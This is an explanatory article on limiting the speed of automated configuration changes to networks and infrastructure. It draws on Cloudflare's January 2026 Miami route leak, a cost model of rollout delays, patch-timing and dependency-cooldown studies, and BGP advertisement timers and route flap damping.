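# Speed limits on automated configuration changes to critical infrastructure

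## How an automated change reaches live equipment

Routers, cloud servers and power-grid controllers run software with settings that can be changed while the equipment is working. A configuration change alters those settings, or other data the equipment uses, without installing a new version of the software. It may add a customer's address to a list, close a port on a firewall or determine which routes a network announces to each of its neighbours. Large operators make such changes all day, mostly through programs, and a wrong one can take a service offline in many countries within seconds. Many operators therefore use speed caps, which are rules that limit when, how often or how widely a change takes effect. A cap leaves time to notice a mistake or an intrusion, but it can delay a repair for just as long.

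*RoutingBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents analyse data-centre network routing, reports how often one global cloud network was changed in the week of 26 February 2025. Device records and templates were updated 1.28 times an hour, or about 31 times a day. Routing settings changed 3.86 times a day and packet filters 3.57 times. Including the remaining categories, the total was about 43 changes a day.

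Some configuration changes cause outages. *Astragalus* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automatic repair of router settings, attributes 35.4% of the network incidents at one large, unnamed cloud provider over five years to misconfiguration. The share may differ at other providers, but *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites industry reports in which configuration and deployment changes are the largest single trigger of cloud outages.

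### From a request to every server

Engineers divide a network into a control plane, which determines and distributes settings, and a data plane, which carries traffic according to those settings. A change starts in the control plane as a request from an engineer, a customer, a scheduled program or, more recently, an AI agent with write access. Write access allows the agent to change live equipment as well as recommend changes.

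*Introducing Quicksilver*, by Plouviez, describes how a change then spreads at Cloudflare, whose servers stand between websites and their visitors. When a customer edits the record that directs traffic to a website, a central interface writes the new value to a small group of machines at the top of a tree. Intermediate machines query that group, and individual servers query the intermediate machines, until every server has its own copy. Each update carries a number one higher than the last, so a server can tell when it has missed one. When Plouviez wrote, the tree covered 200 cities in 90 countries, and a change went through it in seconds.

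Cloudflare's servers hold local copies so that each data centre can keep working when it loses contact with the central system. As a result, a bad value soon reaches thousands of machines and stays there even if the source is switched off, until a correction travels down the same tree.

Propagation time is the time from when a change is accepted until it takes effect on every intended device. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that a new record or security rule reaches 90% of servers within seconds, but that figure excludes the slowest 10%.

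New software spreads much more slowly than a new configuration value, partly because a running program can pick up a new value the next time it checks, whereas a new version has to replace the old one on every machine. In 2015 Cloudflare's engineers had to steer traffic away from a server before they could upgrade it fully. They did this once a quarter, Plouviez recalls, and an upgrade could take several months to reach the whole fleet. That figure is old, and most of the company's services can now upgrade without interruption.

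Companies also deliberately require software to pass checks as it is released. Cloudflare releases software first to its own employees' traffic, then to growing percentages of customers, beginning with those on the free plan. If an anomaly appears at any step, the release can be reversed automatically. In December 2025, the company admitted that it had never applied this method to changes in settings.

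Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, studied thirty incidents, ten of which began with a deployment of code or settings, and concluded that configuration changes are as risky as code changes but often get less testing and a less gradual release. At one organisation in their sample, settings could be deployed worldwide in seconds, while code took hours or days, partly because it was released one region at a time. InfoQ's *Configuration as a Control Plane* adds that configuration changes may partly bypass the usual test pipelines.

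At least for routing, settings are more than data. Gu and colleagues compare a routing policy to a program. The policy is a set of rules, each with a condition and an action, which the control plane evaluates to produce routes. Routers then pass the results to one another over several rounds, so an edit to one statement may alter paths across the entire network.

### Routes, hijacks and leaks

The worked case below involves internet routing. The internet consists of tens of thousands of independent networks, according to *Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience* (2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A network, or group of networks, that presents one routing policy to the rest is called an autonomous system (AS) and has its own number. Autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses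 they can reach, in blocks called prefixes. Each AS that passes on an announcement adds its number to a list called the AS path, which shows the receiver which networks lie between it and the destination.

Business relationships determine which routes an AS should pass on. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, while two peers exchange traffic for their own customers. An AS should therefore pass a route learned from a peer or provider only to its customers. Sending it to another peer or provider causes a route leak, which *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines as the propagation of an announcement beyond its intended scope. A hijack is an announcement of addresses by a network not entitled to them. BGP itself offers little protection against either because, as NIST points out in a separate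 guide, networks implicitly trust the information they receive from each other.

Operators have since added a check from outside the protocol. Under the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the holder of a prefix publishes a signed Route Origin Authorization (ROA) that names the AS allowed to announce it, and other networks compare incoming announcements with these records. *Cloudflare 1.1.1.1 incident on June 27, 2024* (Herdes, Zhang and Ryan, 2024) explains the check in its account of a hijack and a leak that together cut some users off from a public Cloudflare service. A ROA covers only the origin of a route, not the path the route has taken since.

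### The Miami leak of January 2026

On 22 January 2026, Cloudflare's automation caused a route leak that lasted 25 minutes. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) gives the timeline and reproduces the change.

Cloudflare had been sending some traffic for its data centre in Bogotá through Miami, but upgrades had made the detour unnecessary. To clean up the configuration, Cloudflare added a change to its automation repository at 19:52 UTC, and at 20:25 the automation ran on a single router in Miami. It removed one line, a reference to the list of Bogotá prefixes, from nine policies that control what the router announces to its neighbours.

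In the policy that Herdes and Strickx print in full, deleting the list left only one condition, that the route be of type "internal". In the router's operating system, that type includes every route that Cloudflare's routers share among themselves by BGP, even one that originally came from an outside network. The policy therefore approved all the prefixes that Cloudflare circulates on its backbone under IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems, and the router announced them to all its BGP neighbours in Miami. The deletion had widened the filter, an effect that is easy to miss in a list of deletions.

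The leaked prefixes included some belonging to Meta. Cloudflare had learned them from Meta as a peer, and now offered them to Lumen, one of its transit providers. Sriram and colleagues call this a Type 4 leak; the incident also included Type 3, in which routes from a provider go to a peer. The AS path still began with Meta's genuine number, so checking it against a ROA would have found nothing wrong. Traffic followed the leaked routes and congested the link between Miami and Atlanta. Some Cloudflare customers had lost packets and delays. Filters on the company's routers, which accept only traffic for Cloudflare and its customers, discarded about 12 gigabits per second at the peak.

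The leak spread much faster than people reacted to it. Public route collectors, which record BGP announcements from many networks, logged leaked Meta prefixes between 20:26 and 20:27, less than two minutes after the automation ran. The network team began investigating at 20:40 and declared an incident at 20:44. At 20:50 an operator manually reversed the change and paused the automation on that router. Detection time, which runs from a bad change's first effect on a live device to the decision to stop it, was between 15 and 25 minutes.

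Pausing the automation mattered as much as reversing the change, because the faulty change remained in the repository until 21:47 and another run before then could have put it back on the router. Cloudflare switched the automation back on at 22:40, nearly two hours after the leak had ended.

There was also a 33-minute wait between the merge and the run, longer than the leak itself, and any checks made during it missed the error. Cloudflare's listed remedies included an automatic test that would check a change for empty or erroneous policy terms before it reached a router.

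### When, how often, how much

A speed cap can limit three quantities, and the Miami case helps to keep them apart.

The first is when a change takes effect. A rule may hold every change for an hour, or impose a bake time, the minimum wait at one stage of a rollout before the next begins. A wait before the first device is useful only if a person or a program examines the change in the meantime, which is why the 33 minutes in Miami didn't help. A wait between the first device and the second requires less scrutiny of the change, because somebody watching the traffic can see the fault there without understanding the faulty line.

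Limits on how often changes may occur restrain a program that keeps rewriting settings, or an intruder who needs many separate steps. They don't prevent a single disastrous change, and the Miami failure came from one run. They can also be more restrictive than they seem. At one change an hour, the cloud network in *RoutingBench* could make only 24 of its 43 daily changes, so its backlog would grow by 19 a day. Its engineers would presumably start bundling changes into larger ones, which are harder to check and reverse.

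A cap on how much may change at once limits the share of devices or customers that a change can affect, which engineers often call its "blast radius". The cap's effect depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The Miami change touched only one router in a network that spans hundreds of cities, so a rule that no change may touch more than 1% of routers would have allowed it, even though it was very large when measured in routes announced to the outside world. A cap on size alone also doesn't limit the total effect of repeated changes. A program that may alter 1% of servers at a time, with no wait between steps, can alter all of them in a hundred steps, which takes under two minutes if each step takes a second. Practical schemes therefore combine a cap on size with other limits. In a staged rollout, for instance, a change goes to successively larger groups of devices, with a health check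 between groups.

### What speed and delay each cost

A fast channel delivers every change it accepts equally quickly, whoever sent it. Cloudflare's engineers valued theirs because it let them respond to new attacks at once; "The speed is a feature", the company wrote. In December 2025 they were using it to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability in React, a widely used programming framework, when one of their changes caused failures for 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. In November a faulty, automatically generated data file had spread the same way and disrupted traffic for over two hours. An intruder with an engineer's credentials could have sent a change to the edge of the network in the same few seconds. BGP also spreads route leaks whether they are accidental or malicious. Sriram and colleagues judge most leaks to be accidental, but they warn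 that some are malicious and that a detour can let a third party eavesdrop.

After those two outages, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". In spring 2026, it reported that most of its internal configuration changes now go out gradually.

Delaying changes can also do harm by delaying repairs. If every change on the Miami router had required a one-hour wait, including the operator's reversal at 20:50, the leak would have lasted 85 minutes instead of 25. This wait would add to the time people need to find the fault. At the provider that Gu and colleagues studied, automatic verification mostly finishes within 3 minutes, but 45.8% of incidents take operators more than 10 minutes to locate and repair, and the worst took 5 hours. Safeguards unrelated to rollout can also delay repairs. In both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages, its access controls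 kept staff from reaching the tools they needed for the repair.

Staged rollouts also cause daily problems, even when nothing breaks. KL and colleagues report that each paused rollout at Meta lengthens the queue behind it and leaves more machines in a half-changed state. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, argues that smaller companies should not bother with staged configuration at all, because it slows every deployment and they need fast iteration more than stability.

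One compromise is to delay new settings but let reversals through at once. This requires operators to keep the "last known good", the most recent configuration believed to work, so that a system can return to it. It needs to be recent because an older configuration may no longer work. One incident that Sillito and Kutomi examined began when a company accidentally deployed a set of its own configurations that was twelve months old, and several services that depended on them failed.

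## How much delay is worth having

The simple algebraic model below compares the damage a delay prevents with the harm it causes by making urgent changes late. The model is an illustration that does not describe any real network, and several of its inputs are invented.

### How far a bad change gets

Suppose a faulty change spreads evenly to N sites over a propagation time of T minutes, and each site fails as soon as the change arrives. Operators notice D minutes after the first failure and stop the spread at once. They then need R more minutes to undo the change at the sites it reached.

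If D is shorter than T, the change gets to a fraction D/T of the sites. The first of them is out of order for D + R minutes and the last for only R, so the average is D/2 + R. The total damage, counted in site-minutes (one site out of order for one minute), is

N × (D/T) × (D/2 + R)

With 200 sites, D at 5 minutes and R at 10, a change that spreads over 10 minutes hits half the sites and loses 1,250 site-minutes, while one that spreads over 45 minutes hits 11% of them and loses about 278. These propagation times are realistic. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which delivers websites from more than 210 sites, went from 5–10 minutes to about 45 after two outages in October 2025 (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*).

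If D is longer than T, the change reaches every site before anyone acts, and the damage is N × (D + R − T/2). The delay still helps a little, but only because the later sites fail later.

| Propagation time | Operators notice after 5 minutes | Operators notice after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 100% of sites, 3,000 site-minutes | 100% of sites, 6,000 site-minutes |
| 10 minutes | 50%, 1,250 | 100%, 5,000 |
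| 20 minutes | 25%, 625 | 100%, 4,000 |
| 45 minutes | 11%, 278 | 44%, 1,778 |

Cloudflare's engineers took 15 to 25 minutes to stop the Miami leak, so the right-hand column isn't especially pessimistic. When detection is that slow, spreading a change over 20 minutes prevents only a third of the damage.

### The price of waiting

Good changes have to wait too. Let p be the share of changes that are bad and b the harm that a bad change does per site-minute. Let q be the share that are urgent, such as a block on an attack in progress, and u the harm for each site-minute that an urgent change is late. Because the spread is even, the average site waits T/2. The expected cost of a change, per site, is then

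p × b × (D/T) × (D/2 + R) + q × u × T/2

The left-hand term shrinks as T grows and the right-hand term rises. Their sum is smallest at

T = √( 2pbD(D/2 + R) / (qu) )

as long as this comes to at least D. Suppose that one change in a thousand is bad (p = 0.001), that one in a hundred is urgent (q = 0.01), and that a minute of failure does 20 times the harm of a minute's lateness (b/u = 20). With D and R as before, the best propagation time is the square root of 250, or about 16 minutes.

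Nobody knows p, q or b/u precisely, but rough estimates are enough to choose a reasonable delay. In this example, any T between 10 and 25 minutes raises the expected cost by at most 11% above the minimum, and an operator who discovers that bad changes are four times as common as expected should only double the delay. Faster detection helps more than fine-tuning T, since halving D to 2.5 minutes cuts the best T to about 11 minutes and the expected cost by a third. Slower recovery makes the best T longer. Azure Front Door took about 4.5 hours to recover from one of its October outages. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a recovery target of 10 minutes, set since then. With R at 4.5 hours, the best T in the example would be 74 minutes.

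Sometimes the best delay is zero. A delay shorter than D holds up every urgent change but still lets the bad ones get everywhere, so if urgent changes matter enough, sending everything at once does less harm. With D at 5 and R at 10, zero is best when p × b is less than about 0.56 times q × u. Above that level, the best T jumps to about 8 minutes, so a delay of two or three minutes is always too long or too short.

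The model does not account for rollouts that go in steps, differences in importance between sites, or the problems a half-changed network can cause. It also treats D as independent of T, although a slow rollout breaks fewer sites at first, which makes the failure harder for monitors to detect. If an alarm went off only after 250 site-minutes of failure, a 10-minute rollout would trigger it in 5 minutes, but a 45-minute rollout would take 10.6 minutes. The slower rollout would then cause about 721 site-minutes of damage, rather than the 278 expected if detection still took 5 minutes. That is still well below the 1,250 for the 10-minute rollout, but much of the benefit is lost.

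Using a single average value of D also understates the damage, because damage grows more than proportionally with D. If operators find nine out of ten faults after one minute each and the tenth after 41 minutes, the average is still 5 minutes. But the 45-minute rollout then loses an average of about 598 site-minutes per fault, more than twice what the formula gives for a constant D of 5 minutes.

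### Protection, detection and reaction

Security specialists have a rule built from the same quantities. In *Time-based security explained*, Winn Schwartau (1998) proposed judging a defence by whether its protection lasts longer than detection and reaction together (P > D + R).

Schwartau illustrates the condition with a jewellery robbery. The police need 20 seconds to analyse the alarm call, 20 more to call a car, and between one and four minutes to drive to the shop. The robbers expect to have two minutes. If the window gives no protection, P is zero and the shop's only defence is D + R, which he puts at 121 seconds. Bullet-proof glass that held for longer would satisfy the condition. Elsewhere he calls the time an intruder has to do damage "exposure time" and uses it to measure the greatest risk to a network. He would rather speed up detection and reaction than rely on protection, which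 he considers impossible to measure.

A delay on configuration changes is an unusual protection because its length is known exactly. If an operator holds every change for an hour, P is 60 minutes. If nobody finds the fault during the delay, detection begins only after P has run out and the condition fails, as it did after the 33-minute wait in Miami. During a rollout, stopping the spread saves every site whose turn comes after D, so the change reaches only the fraction D/T of sites.

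Quick detection doesn't help if nobody is available to react. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with the hijacking of Ethiopian Airlines flight ET-702 on 17 February 2014. The co-pilot told ground control that he had taken over the aircraft and meant to fly to Geneva, where it landed at 6:02. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it didn't operate before 8:00 on weekdays, during lunch breaks, or at weekends. *The Speed of Security* argues similarly that firewalls and intrusion detectors on computer networks are only sensors, and that trained people have to watch them day and night.

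Detection time depends on whether the harm is visible. Farhang and Grossklags found 150 cases of hacking or malicious software with an exact discovery time in a public database of data breaches. Discovery took 198 days on average, with a range of 10 hours to 6 years. Victims discovered only a third of the breaches within 60 days. Only four cases had exact figures for both the theft of data and its discovery, and in all four the theft came first, so Schwartau's condition failed.

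Those breaches are a small, self-selected sample. A setting that takes a website down is usually obvious within minutes, but an intruder who opens a port in a firewall causes no outage. If such a change takes months to find, any rollout slow enough to contain it would be too slow for an operator to accept.

### When to install a patch

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002), the classic study of this trade-off, examines how long an administrator should wait before installing a security fix. A patch is new software, not a configuration change, but the dilemma is similar. Installing a patch early risks getting a defective one, while waiting risks a break-in through a hole that is now publicly known.

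Their model compares two costs at each time t after the patch comes out. Patching costs the effort of installation plus p_fail(t), the probability that the patch is defective, times the expense of recovering from a defective one. Not patching costs p_breach(t), the probability of a break-in, times the expense of cleaning up after it. As other people install the patch and report problems, p_fail falls. Meanwhile p_breach rises as attack tools spread. The administrator should install the patch as soon as the cost of patching is no greater than the cost of not patching. If installation is nearly free and a break-in costs C times as much to repair as a defective patch, this becomes

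p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t)

To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and checked whether the vendor had later revised or withdrawn each patch. No patch appeared for 24 entries. Of the 112 patches released, 92 stood unchanged and 20, or about 18%, were faulty. Vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce a fault. The mean was 64 days because a few faults took far longer, one of them 500 days. For 16 of the 20, the vendor released a corrected patch with the announcement, but three of the corrected patches were also faulty.

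They had no comparable figure for p_breach. Attack reports left out victims who had told nobody. The Honeynet Project's decoy computers showed that a Linux machine with security holes known for months might survive only a few days on the internet, but this was little help in estimating the risk at any particular company. So they based their advice on only one side of their inequality. They looked for bends in the curve of problems resolved over time, found them at about 10 and 30 days, and advised administrators to patch at one or the other.

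They also conceded that the bends might be accidents of a small sample. The 10-day figure looks weak on their own numbers. The median fault took 17.5 days to be discovered, so at least half of the 20 faults were still unknown on day ten, and roughly one in ten of the patches that still looked sound was faulty. Thirty days was better in this respect. Shostack, a co-author, recalled in a later mailing-list post that about one patch in six was replaced, mostly within about 30 days.

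### What later studies change

The main later test, *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022), adds the missing data on attacks. It uses public reports of more than 350 campaigns by 86 highly skilled attack groups between 2008 and 2020. For five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, it compares the campaigns month by month with the versions a company would have been running under different update policies. It counts a campaign as a potential success if the campaign exploited the version the company would have been running at the time.

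Between 22% and 58% of the campaigns could have succeeded against a company that always updated immediately. A one-month delay raised this to 58–64%, three months to 72–75%, and seven months to 86–88%. The first range is wide because many reports give only the month of an attack. The low figure applies if the update came before any attack in the same month, and the high figure applies if it came after.

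A 10-day wait falls within that first range, so the study doesn't show whether it adds almost no risk or almost as much as a one-month wait. The findings are less favorable to the 30-day advice. Di Tizio and colleagues estimated that the odds of compromise after a one-month delay were about five to six times those in the best case for immediate updating. They also found that attackers first exploited roughly 40% of the vulnerabilities before publication and another 27% within a month afterward.

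The comparison shows that many late updates achieve very little. A company that updated only when someone had published a vulnerability in its current version, and then took a month, faced attack success rates of 61–67%. Installing every update a month late gave similar rates, 58–64%, but required 357 updates instead of 44. This doesn't settle when to patch, because the comparison leaves out the damage that defective updates do. It also assumes that a campaign, once started, continued until 2020, which probably exaggerates the number of attacks.

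*Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) argues that vendors expose systems to significant risk when they rank operating-system updates by apparent importance to security so that users can put some of them off, and that vendors should make it practical to install every fix promptly. This conflicts less with the 2022 comparison than it seems to, because the company in that study responds to every published vulnerability, whatever its rating. Neither study supports leaving a known vulnerability unfixed for long.

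Deliberate waiting has become popular again since 2025, this time as a defence against malicious updates. Most programs rely on packages written by other people, and a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot can propose each new version as soon as it appears. In July 2025 GitHub let projects set a "cooldown", a minimum age a version must reach before Dependabot proposes it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects. Nearly all of the configurations still in place at the end of April 2026 used one general delay, and in 64% of those it was seven days. GitHub has since made a three-day wait the default, though security updates skip it (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

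Three to seven days is much shorter than ten to thirty, probably because of faster detection. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, several of which ended within hours when the malicious version was removed. Datadog, a monitoring company, reports that the malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package, were discovered after about three hours and that the packages in another attack were live for about four. A 12-hour cooldown would have stopped both attacks from spreading. Widely reported attacks are ones that somebody caught, so they don't show how long the others last.

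A cooldown also depends on someone else looking for problems in the meantime. Beattie and colleagues had already noted that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who haven't set a cooldown become unpaid testers for those who have. In a forum thread that carlana opened about this essay, someone who had written an earlier post in favour of cooldowns replied that the testers are security companies, which earn money by finding malicious packages quickly and had done so in several recent attacks. Willison (2026), a programmer, still calls cooldowns the best defence available, while describing them as a "hope" that someone else will spot the attack.

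A large network's settings exist nowhere else, and no outside company scans them. The operator therefore has to test a change on the first sites that receive it, and have its own staff or programs watch those sites.

### When the fault is deliberate

Averages work tolerably for accidents, which don't depend on how well the operator is prepared. They work less well for attacks, because an attacker can choose the moment, the change and the channel.

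Suppose that operators notice a fault within 5 minutes during the day but need 45 at night. With a 16-minute rollout to 200 sites, a bad change causes about 780 site-minutes of disruption by day and 9,400 by night, twelve times as much. If engineers make most changes during working hours, most accidents happen then too, and the average from past incidents will understate the harm a bad change can do at night. Someone who knew the Swiss Air Force's operating hours could have timed a hijacking to avoid it, though nothing in the account of flight ET-702 suggests that the co-pilot did. Operators can plan for the slowest shift, but in this example, limiting a bad night-time change to a tenth of the sites before anyone notices would take a rollout of seven and a half hours. Suspending routine automated changes while nobody is on duty is probably less of a burden.

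An intruder who can choose the change makes the other inputs unreliable. A p of 0.001 describes an operator's ordinary changes, but an intruder's change is certain to be bad. The intruder can aim it at the most valuable sites, which raises b, or use it to lock staff out of their repair tools, which raises R. Worst of all, the change can do nothing visible until the rollout is complete, so that D is longer than T however large T is. Datadog expects attackers to respond to cooldowns this way, by making malicious code wait them out. Some attackers are patient enough to do so. Tanaka and colleagues recall that whoever planted the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust before the backdoor was discovered in 2024.

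An operator gains more from examining the content of a dormant change than from waiting longer. The operator can also restore a known safe state at regular intervals, without waiting for an alarm. Farhang and Grossklags model this as a game in which attacker and defender both act periodically, and use it to calculate how often the defender should reset the system. Frequent resets are expensive, but they limit how long an intruder can stay unnoticed.

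If an operator gives urgent changes a fast path that skips some or all of the usual delay, q falls in the ordinary channel and the formula gives a longer T there. But an intruder who can use the fast path avoids that delay, so the only T that matters against them is that of the fastest channel they can reach.

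## Timers, damping and prefix limits in internet routing

An operator can halt a rollout on its own equipment partway through, but a route that has left its home network is harder to stop because every AS that accepts it passes it on under its own rules and nobody controls them all. Any mechanism for slowing its spread must therefore already be in the routers. BGP routers have long had such limits: a timer that spaces out messages about the same prefix, a penalty system that suspends unstable routes, and a cap on how many prefixes a neighbour may send. Engineers designed them mainly to protect routers from overload, but each can also delay or cut off traffic that had a working path.

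### The advertisement interval

After a router sends a neighbour an update about a prefix, it must wait before sending that neighbour another about the same prefix. The current standard, *BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006), calls this wait the minimum route advertisement interval. It suggests 30 seconds between routers in different autonomous systems and 5 seconds between routers in the same one, where fast agreement matters more. Each router multiplies the interval by a random factor between 0.75 and 1 whenever it sets the timer, so that updates don't all go out in bursts.

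The interval delays a router's announcements but not its routing decisions. Suppose a router's best route to a prefix changes at 0, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. The router starts using each new route immediately, but announces only the first change at once and the last when the timer expires. Its neighbours never receive the two in between. Rekhter says the purpose is to save bandwidth on the links and processing power in the routers that process the updates.

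Routes change several times in quick succession mostly because of the way BGP handles the loss of a destination. Suppose networks A, B and C are all linked to one another and to the same destination, which then goes offline. A drops its direct route but still has a stored route through B, so it switches to that and announces it. Meanwhile, B may be switching to a route through C, and C to one through A. All of these routes are dead, but each network discards its route only when further updates arrive. The networks then try longer and longer dead routes until none are left, a process engineers call path exploration.

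*Delayed Internet Routing Convergence* (Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues, 2001) describes an order of messages in this three-network case that takes 48 steps to settle. In the worst case, the number of routes to try grows factorially with the number of networks. The timer prevents most of this exploration. While a router waits, updates from all its neighbours come in, so it can discard every dead route of one length before it announces a longer one. A four-network example with the timer settles in 13 steps. But exploration with the timer proceeds in rounds of up to 30 seconds each, and the number of rounds rises with the number of networks.

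Over two years, Labovitz and colleagues announced and withdrew routes to their own test addresses more than 250,000 times through five large internet providers. To measure how long rerouting took, they logged the updates that reached them from over 25 providers. After a failure, traffic took three minutes on average to move to a backup path, and sometimes as long as fifteen, though many engineers had believed it would move within about 30 seconds. While routes were changing over, packet loss to a sample of 100 websites rose from under 1% to as much as 32%.

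New routes spread much faster than failures. When a route appeared or a shorter one replaced a longer one, all the monitored providers settled within 90 seconds in 70% of cases. When a route disappeared or traffic had to move to a longer path, they settled that quickly in only 5% of cases.

Labovitz and colleagues blamed nearly all of the delay on interactions between the timer and router manufacturers' design choices. An AS discards any route whose path already contains its own number, since following it would send traffic in a circle. Most routers made this check only on receipt, so a route that was certain to be rejected could wait up to 30 seconds at the sender before the receiver discarded it. The simulated networks settled in a single 30-second round when senders also made the check and withdrawals were exempt from the timer.

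The exemption for withdrawals was disputed. The standard in force at the time applied the timer only to announcements, so that routers would quickly stop sending traffic along routes that no longer worked. But a router that sends withdrawals immediately may report a destination as unreachable just before another router in the same AS supplies a backup route, and its customers then lose a connection they could have kept. At least one large manufacturer had decided to delay withdrawals as well. The 2006 standard applies the timer to both announcements and withdrawals.

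### Choosing the interval

In 2001, Griffin and Premore simulated BGP with a range of intervals and measured convergence time, the time routers take to settle on stable routes after a change. As the interval grew from zero, convergence time fell steeply, reached a minimum and then rose roughly in a straight line. If the interval is too short, routers send so many dead routes that their neighbours' processors fall behind, and if it is too long, routers hold final routes that they aren't yet allowed to send. Up to a point, then, delaying messages makes the final route arrive sooner, whereas delay in the earlier rollout model always made a good change arrive later.

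The best interval differed between simulated networks, so it is difficult to recommend one number for the whole internet. Jakma, in a draft for the body that maintains the BGP standard, called the optimum "hard to estimate, never mind calculate" and proposed withdrawing the suggested values and leaving the choice to manufacturers. The draft was due to expire in March 2012, and the proposal has not become part of the standard. A draft revision from July 2026, *BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2026), still suggests 30 and 5 seconds but now requires manufacturers to cap the wait.

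Manufacturers have set different defaults anyway. Nokia's *Minimum Route Advertisement Interval* lists a default of 30 seconds for every session on one line of routers, including sessions inside an AS. Lewis (2009) recalled in *iBGP advertisement interval*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, that Juniper's default between ASes was zero.

This variety in the minimum route advertisement interval (MRAI) can cause its own problems. *There's something about MRAI*, a theoretical study, constructs networks in which mixed timer settings lead to an exponential number of updates, and it recommends caution in changing them. More encouragingly, *BGP convergence in an MRAI-free Internet* simulates an internet-sized set of ASes and finds that convergence improved as more of them dropped the timer, until only about 10% still used it. Below that share, the number of messages that followed the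 loss of a route rose sharply. A small minority of networks that wait thus seems to filter out many unnecessary updates for the rest, rather as users who install new software packages immediately test them for users who wait.

Operators still notice the delay. *Soliciting your opinions on Internet routing* (Snijders, 2017), another mailing-list message, quotes an operator, Norddahl, who found that incoming traffic could take 5 to 15 minutes to settle after a provider link went down. Heitz (2017), a Cisco engineer, blamed the advertisement interval for such waits and thought that setting it to zero on all routers might cut them from minutes to seconds. He warned that any instability would then cause "some serious flapping", with routes repeatedly disappearing and returning. *A survey on BGP MRAI timer values in practice* (Heitz, 2021), a later message, explains that redundant connections multiply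 the updates from a single change and that the interval reduces this.

For planned work, an operator can avoid most of the wait by using a procedure called graceful shutdown, which moves traffic to other routes before the session closes. The procedure doesn't help with unplanned failures, such as a broken cable.

### How damping works

An interval of 30 seconds smooths out short bursts, but it doesn't hold back the updates from a faulty link that fails every few minutes. In the 1990s, such links caused enough updates to strain router processors. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) describes a remedy meant to reduce this load and prevent sustained oscillation without slowing convergence for routes that are usually stable.

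A router with damping keeps a penalty score for each prefix from each neighbour. Every change to the route adds a fixed number of points, and the score decays exponentially between changes. When the score goes above a suppression threshold, the router stops using the route, even if the route is working. It uses the route again only after the score falls below a lower reuse threshold. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) lists the default settings of the two main manufacturers at the time.

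| Setting | Cisco | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a withdrawal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Points for a return after withdrawal | 0 | 1,000 |
| Points for a change of path or other attribute | 500 | 500 |
| Suppression threshold | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Reuse threshold | 750 | 750 |
| Half-life of the score | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest suppression | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

With a half-life of 15 minutes, a score of P falls after t minutes to

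P × 2^(−t/15)

and takes 15 × log₂(P/750) minutes to reach the reuse threshold. A score of 3,000, for instance, falls to 1,500 after 15 minutes and to 750 after 30. If the route changes again during that half hour, the router adds more points and the wait gets longer.

Suppose a Cisco router has the default settings, and a link at one of its neighbours fails three times, two minutes apart. The first withdrawal brings the score to 1,000. By the second, the score has decayed to 912, and the new points raise it to 1,912, just under the threshold. The third raises it to 2,743, and the router suppresses the route. Even if the link stays up from then on, the router won't use the route for another 28 minutes.

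Damping does not suppress routes whose failures are far enough apart. If a link fails once every 15 minutes, the score halves between failures, so it approaches 2,000 but never exceeds it. The link can fail 96 times a day without suppression. This is consistent with the original aim, since four withdrawals an hour are little work for a router, but it means damping isn't a general test of whether a route is reliable.

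### Why damping suppressed stable routes

Damping is based on the assumption that many updates about a prefix mean an unstable link. Mao and colleagues showed that this assumption fails during path exploration, because one withdrawal at the source can cause a series of updates further away.

Their basic example has five networks, all linked to one another, and an outside network X connected to only one of them. The first network withdraws its route to a destination once. The network next to X then tries three dead routes before giving up, so X receives three announcements and a withdrawal. Each path change adds 500 points and the withdrawal adds 1,000, which brings the score at X to slightly under 2,500. That is above Cisco's threshold but below Juniper's. When the destination comes back, the new announcement adds another 1,000 points and takes a Juniper router over the limit too. X is then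 cut off from a destination that has failed only once.

The advertisement interval spaces these updates about 30 seconds apart, but a score with a 15-minute half-life decays by only 2.3% in that time. The router therefore scores several rounds of exploration almost as if they had arrived together. If the score decayed fast enough to prevent exploration from triggering damping, many of the faulty links that damping was meant to catch would also escape it.

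In simulations of fully connected groups of networks, Mao and colleagues withdrew a route once, announced it again 500 seconds later and measured how long networks attached to the group from outside took to regain a usable route. This took under 30 seconds with damping off. With damping on, the time increased with the size of the group, up to about an hour, the longest suppression that the settings allowed. Networks inside the group kept a usable route throughout because they all had direct links to the first network, which had changed its own route too few times to be suppressed.

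They also simulated a small piece of the real internet, taken from earlier measurements by Labovitz, because fully connected groups are a severe test. With damping, the returning route took an average of 243 seconds to become usable again, compared with under 2 seconds without it. A router suppressed the route in 11 of the 50 runs. An operator might shorten the advertisement interval to speed up recovery, but with damping on, cutting it from 30 seconds to 5 slowed recovery further. Routers then suppressed the route in 26 runs, and the average rose to 558 seconds.

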